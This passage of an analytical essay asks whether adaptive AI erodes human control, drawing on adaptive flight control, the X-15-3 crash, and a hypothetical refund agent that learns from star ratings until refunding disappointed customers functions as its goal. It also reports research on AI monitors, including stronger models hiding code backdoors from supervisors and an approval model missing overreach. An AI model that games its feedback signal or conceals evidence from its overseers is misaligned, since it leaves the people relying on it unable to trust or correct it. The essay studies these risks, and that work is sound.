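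Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known of those checkers programs, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. But he also noted that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 partly because he expected computers to stay far simpler than brains, and that the technology had since developed in ways Wiener couldn't have foreseen.

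Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from. A system that learns that disappointed customers give five stars after a refund does so by applying rules that people wrote to ratings that people chose to collect. But people can't foresee everything that follows from the rules they write, and Samuel himself didn't know how to beat his own program. Wiener had begun by rejecting the inference that people can always intervene because "nothing comes out that wasn't put in". Samuel's reply is useful against the idea that a machine must want something before people can lose control of it, but Wiener's argument about speed did not depend on the machine having a will.

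### Adaptation that gives people more control

Engineers have long used adaptation to get more control over a machine, which counts against the view that unexamined internal states are bad in themselves. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the method to autopilots. Moving an aircraft's control surfaces has less effect in the thin air at high altitude, so fixed autopilot settings can be right at one height and badly wrong at another.

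In model-reference adaptive control, an engineer writes down how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the controller keeps adjusting its own settings until the aircraft responds that way. The simplest version has one equation for the real aircraft and one for the desired response, called the reference model:

$$\dot{x}_p = -a\,x_p + b\,u, \qquad \dot{x}_m = -a_m x_m + b_m r$$

Here $x_p$ is how fast the aircraft is rolling, $x_m$ is how fast it should be rolling, $r$ is what the pilot asks for, and $u$ is how far the control surfaces move. A dot means the rate of change. The number $a$ describes how strongly the air damps the roll, and $b$ how strongly the surfaces act on it. The controller knows neither. It uses two adjustable settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

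$$u = \theta_1 r - \theta_2 x_p$$

If it knew $a$ and $b$, it could make the aircraft match the reference model exactly by choosing

$$\theta_1^* = \frac{b_m}{b}, \qquad \theta_2^* = \frac{a_m - a}{b}$$

Suppose $a=1$ and the engineer has chosen $a_m=b_m=2$, so that the aircraft should settle at the roll rate the pilot requests. The right settings are 1 and 0.5 at low altitude, where $b=2$, and 4 and 2 at high altitude, where $b=0.5$. An autopilot that kept the low-altitude settings at high altitude would give the pilot only 40% of the requested roll rate. If it kept the high-altitude settings at low altitude, it would give 160%.

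An adaptive controller finds the settings from the error $e = x_p - x_m$:

$$\dot\theta_1 = -\gamma\, e\, r, \qquad \dot\theta_2 = \gamma\, e\, x_p$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how fast it adapts. To show that this is safe, engineers combine the error and the distance of the settings from their correct values into a single quantity:

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \frac{b}{2\gamma}\left[(\theta_1-\theta_1^*)^2 + (\theta_2-\theta_2^*)^2\right], \qquad \dot V = -a_m e^2$$

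$V$ can never rise, so the settings can't grow without limit, and for any bounded request from the pilot the error shrinks towards zero. The settings may never reach their correct values, because many wrong pairs work well enough for the manoeuvres the pilot flies. Nobody chose those values or needs to look at them, and the aircraft still does what the pilot wants. The proof also works for every positive $\gamma$, so on paper an engineer could make the controller adapt ten times as fast without losing anything.

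The proof has conditions, however:

- The equation must have the right form, and settings that produce an exact match must exist.
- The engineer must know whether $b$ is positive or negative, which means knowing which way the surfaces turn the aircraft.
- $a$ and $b$ must stay constant, although in practice slow changes are usually tolerable.
- There must be no measurement noise or outside disturbance.
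- The surfaces must be able to move as far and as fast as the controller orders.

Small violations can do a lot of damage. If the sensor adds a little noise to $x_p$, the same noise enters $e$, so the update for $\theta_2$ contains the square of the noise. Squares are never negative, so these contributions don't cancel out, and the setting can creep upwards for hours while the aircraft seems to fly well. Eventually it may be high enough to set off an oscillation that the simple equation left out. Engineers working on the stability proofs ran into such problems in the 1980s, and much of the later research has aimed to make adaptive controllers robust. One common repair constantly pulls the settings back towards safe values, which makes the controller somewhat less accurate.

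### The X-15

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, at up to 4,519 miles an hour. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 kept its gain, the strength of its corrections, as high as it safely could. It lowered the gain when it detected an oscillation of about one cycle every two seconds, and otherwise raised it. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as good as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

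The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. The data reaching the ground became erratic, but the flight controller kept telling him he was looking good. The aircraft drifted slowly to the right, and Adams seems to have misread an instrument that had two modes.

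At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. He came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into an oscillation that moved the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could go. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to that oscillation. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to do. He was able to turn the system off but very likely couldn't tell how badly he needed to, which is close to what Wiener had described seven years earlier.

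So adaptation didn't start the accident, but it probably removed the last chance of surviving it. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also stresses the electrical and instrument failures that shaped the pilot's decisions. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace accident to kill a crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is somewhat reassuring, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many crews have flown with such a system.

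Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a modern controller that has a stability proof and allows for the limits of the control surfaces. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The simulation can't support their claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. They assumed that the electrical fault had reduced one control surface's effect by 80%, and their model didn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. A better controller also wouldn't have shown Adams which mode his instrument was in.

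NASA was more cautious with its Space Launch System rocket, keeping a controller with fixed settings and adding a simple adaptive part (NASA, 2015). This part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens it when unwanted vibrations appear. NASA tested it in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. The rocket can now handle a wider range of conditions than it could with the fixed controller alone. Here more adaptivity means more control, because people decided in advance what could change and in response to what.

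### What the refund agent lacks

The refund agent also corrects itself from feedback, but it meets almost none of the conditions that make an adaptive flight controller trustworthy.

| What a flight controller has | What the refund agent has |
|---|---|
| A reference model that states the right response | A loosely worded instruction |
| A gyroscope that measures the actual roll rate | Star ratings, which don't measure whether the shop owed a refund |
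| A few settings to adjust | A memory that can take in any sentence from a well-rated conversation |
| A known direction of correction | Lessons that may help with one complaint and do harm with the next |
| Air, which doesn't learn | Customers, who may learn that sounding disappointed pays |

The first two differences matter most. A controller that compared the aircraft's roll rate with the passengers' mood would also adapt, but no proof would make it safe. The last difference would be a problem even for a shop with perfect records, because customers can change their behaviour in response to what the agent does.

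The premise about unexamined states is therefore true, but it doesn't by itself threaten control. People can leave a system's internal states unexamined if they have good reason to believe it will behave acceptably in any state it might reach. The flight engineer has a proof of this, and the shop could get weaker evidence from the nightly test on 300 saved complaints, which gives the agent something like a reference model.

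### Controlling ends and leaving the means alone

A restaurant owner who trusts the chef doesn't inspect every sauce. The chef may change suppliers, rewrite recipes and reorganise the kitchen without asking, but the owner still controls whether the food is good and the restaurant makes money, which is what matters to them. If people can control results in this way, they don't need to notice every change in methods.

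In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, the highest of their three levels of autonomy. The refund agent shows how hard it is to tell when a system has reached that level. No one gave it the goal of consoling disappointed customers, and it didn't set out to choose a goal of its own. It applied a lesson about how to do its job more and more widely, until the lesson functioned as a goal.

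Wiener doubted that the owner of a very capable machine could hope for much more than that it shared the owner's goals. He compared such a machine to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have dominated a less intelligent master. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. If he was right, the owner of a capable agent has to rely on it having the purpose the owner really wants, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

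To judge whether a chef still shares their ends, the owner can rely on years of meals, the chef's reputation and salary, and the fact that people seldom change their values quickly. An adaptive agent's record is less reliable because the agent may have changed since. Suppose the manager has checked a random sample of conversations and found no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled conversations that took place after the agent last changed in a way that matters.

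| Checked conversations since the last important change, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 10 | 26% |

A chef's tenth year of work adds to the evidence from the first nine. But if an AI agent changes in some important way after every ten checked conversations, the manager never has more than ten checked conversations with the current version to judge it by, however long the agent has worked for the shop.

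Still, control takes much less work if people check results rather than methods, as the objection about ends suggests. One test of results can cover any number of changes in method, so the manager doesn't have to read 300 new memory entries a day. People have to check results often enough to catch harmful changes before they begin to matter. This requirement is weaker than the original premise, and a shop could meet it for slow or reversible harms.

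### AI systems that check AI systems

Human attention doesn't grow with the number of agents, but computing power can. One model can read everything another model writes, and checking work is often easier than doing it, just as many people who couldn't write a detective novel can spot a contradiction in the plot of one.

Research on whether weaker supervisors can check stronger systems has given mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had strong models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Weaker models judging these debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tested supervision in four games and rated the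 players on a chess-style scale. When the rating gap was large enough that the stronger player in chess would take about 91% of the points, supervisors succeeded about half the time in debates, but only about 10% of the time when the stronger model was trying to hide a back door in code.

Newer models have replaced those used in both experiments. Supervisors and the systems they supervise have both improved, so it isn't clear which side this favours. Evidence from deployed systems is also mixed. The model that approves actions for Claude Code missed 17% of a small set of real cases of overreach, and the AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In general, weak supervisors do fairly well when they can see the evidence they need, but poorly when a stronger system is hiding it.

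Adding supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 6 of the shop's 300 new memory entries each day are faulty and a checking model misses 17% of faults. About one bad entry gets through every day. A second checker with the same miss rate would reduce that to about one every six days if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's. If both are copies of one model, they may well miss the same entries, in which case the second checker adds little protection.

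A manager who can't tell whether the agent is sound may not be able to tell whether the checker is, either. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that if humans have a control problem when they switch on an AI, then an AI that switches on another AI has one too. The paper adds that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one. But it deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and it accepts that people can fully control simple programs such as a tic-tac-toe player.

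For ordinary systems, the chain of checkers can end with one simple enough for people to trust. The proof checker Lean made the final check on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and no agent could change its verdict by argument. The shop could similarly use a short program that compares each refund for lateness with the courier's delivery record. The program doesn't learn, so the manager can test it once and rely on its results for as long as the shop's terms stay the same. Where no such program exists, as in judging whether a reply was kind, a person has to check a sample of the checker's verdicts.

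An adaptive checker has the same problem as the agent it checks, because nobody knows how it has changed since people last tested it. A fixed checker stays the same while the agent keeps changing. If the shop stores only replies that pass the check and earn five stars, the stored replies will gradually accumulate faults that the checker can't detect. AI supervision therefore lets people oversee much more than they could alone, as long as they also spend some time checking the supervisors.

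### Pressure in both directions

A business may decide not to run good checks on its AI even if it can afford them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could lead to this throughout an economy. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. As AI speeds up the competition, companies need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over, and essential services come to depend on AI systems that can't be stopped without serious disruption. Armed forces also come to rely on AI, because a force without it would lose to one that has it. People could lose control this way through decisions that each look sensible, without any AI seizing it.

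The account is similar to gradual disempowerment. The pressure grows as the rest of the work speeds up, because the steps that wait on people then take up a larger share of the total time. But Hendrycks and colleagues offer the account as a scenario and don't measure how often a company that keeps people in charge loses to one that doesn't.

Law, liability and customers can push companies to keep checking their AI systems. Suppose a shop's system learns a faulty lesson once every 100 days on average, and each one costs $36,000 before anyone finds it. That is an average loss of $360 a day, and a daily check that would catch the fault costs $200. If the supplier bears three-quarters of the loss, the shop's share is only $90 a day, so it saves money by not checking. If a court or a contract makes the shop repay the supplier, checking becomes the cheaper choice, even for a shop that cares only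 about its own costs. There are real examples of these pressures: Klarna rehired staff after cutting too far, and a tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise. But they are unreliable, and the EU has delayed its duties for high-risk systems by more than a year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a broader reason to doubt that control will erode quickly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. On this view, after a model first beats a hospital's doctors on a test, the hospital still has to change its procedures, insurance and training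 before it hands over decisions, and people can use that time to reform institutions.

This is a better guide than the erosion account to how fast most organisations will adopt AI, judging by agents' much slower progress on messy work. The erosion account fits better inside AI companies, where code is easy to test and competition is fierce. But slow adoption protects people only until they adopt an adaptive system, which then changes at its own speed. Even if the shop takes three years to decide to install a refund agent, the agent can learn a bad lesson in a week.

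Liability is also weakest where losing control would do the most harm. A supplier can sue a shop, but no court can make one great power compensate another for losing control of a military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in such a race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. By comparison, they note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. So the premise about pressure is strong for rival states, fairly strong for AI companies, and weak for a business that is liable for its own mistakes.

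### Whether full control is worth wanting

Nyholm, in the 2022 paper that sets out the dimensions of control, asks whether people should want complete control at all, whereas the argument so far has treated any loss of control as bad. Wanting complete control over another person is wrong. Wanting it over a robot becomes more problematic the more the robot resembles a human being, because the relationship represents something bad even if the robot feels nothing. Control over an AI system that works as an extension of oneself might instead count as self-control, which most people regard as a virtue.

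Vacek (2023), in *Two remarks on the new AI control problem*, replies that the dilemma depends on the word "complete". Considerable control is a more realistic aim, and such control over another human can be acceptable or even desirable when one person answers for what another does or acts on another's behalf. An employer who had no say over what employees did in the company's name would be negligent. If control over people can be legitimate, a robot's resemblance to a person isn't enough to make controlling it wrong.

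Vacek's reply seems right for today's agents, and the refund agent doesn't much resemble a person anyway. Nyholm's worry would become far more serious if AI systems had interests of their own, because the wrong would then be more than symbolic.

Full control also has a practical drawback. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under fully explicit control would stop at once, even in the middle of a motorway, while one that understood the passenger's purpose would find a safe place first. Total obedience makes the passenger responsible for things only the car knows. At the other extreme, a car that drove to the gym because it thought the passenger needed exercise would leave them with too little control. Yampolskiy considers anything short of full control inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. But people can reasonably give up control of many details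 to a refund agent or a car, provided they can still change the goal and correct the result.

### When the argument holds

Whether learning adds to control or takes it away depends first on what a system learns from. Let $x$ be the share of customers who are owed nothing but get a refund, and let the agent's feedback push that share towards some value $m$. If the agent closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each short period, then after $t$ weeks

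$$x(t) = m + (x_0 - m)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

where $x_0$ is the share on the day of approval and $\alpha$ is how fast the agent adapts. The shop started at 4%. Suppose star ratings push the share towards 60%, while feedback based on delivery records would push it towards zero. After ten weeks, the results would be:

| Feedback | Slow learner ($\alpha=0.1$) | Fast learner ($\alpha=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
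| Star ratings | 39% | 57% |
| Delivery records | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The same increase in adaptivity brings one shop closer to its goal and takes the other further away.

More adaptivity means less control when three conditions hold: the system's feedback doesn't match what people want, the resulting changes do harm before anyone compares its results with a better standard, and the people who could make that comparison have too little to lose by skipping it. When people supply the right standard and check against it in time, a system that changes itself constantly can still leave them with more control than a fixed one would. The pilots of the X-15-3 found this on most of its re-entries.
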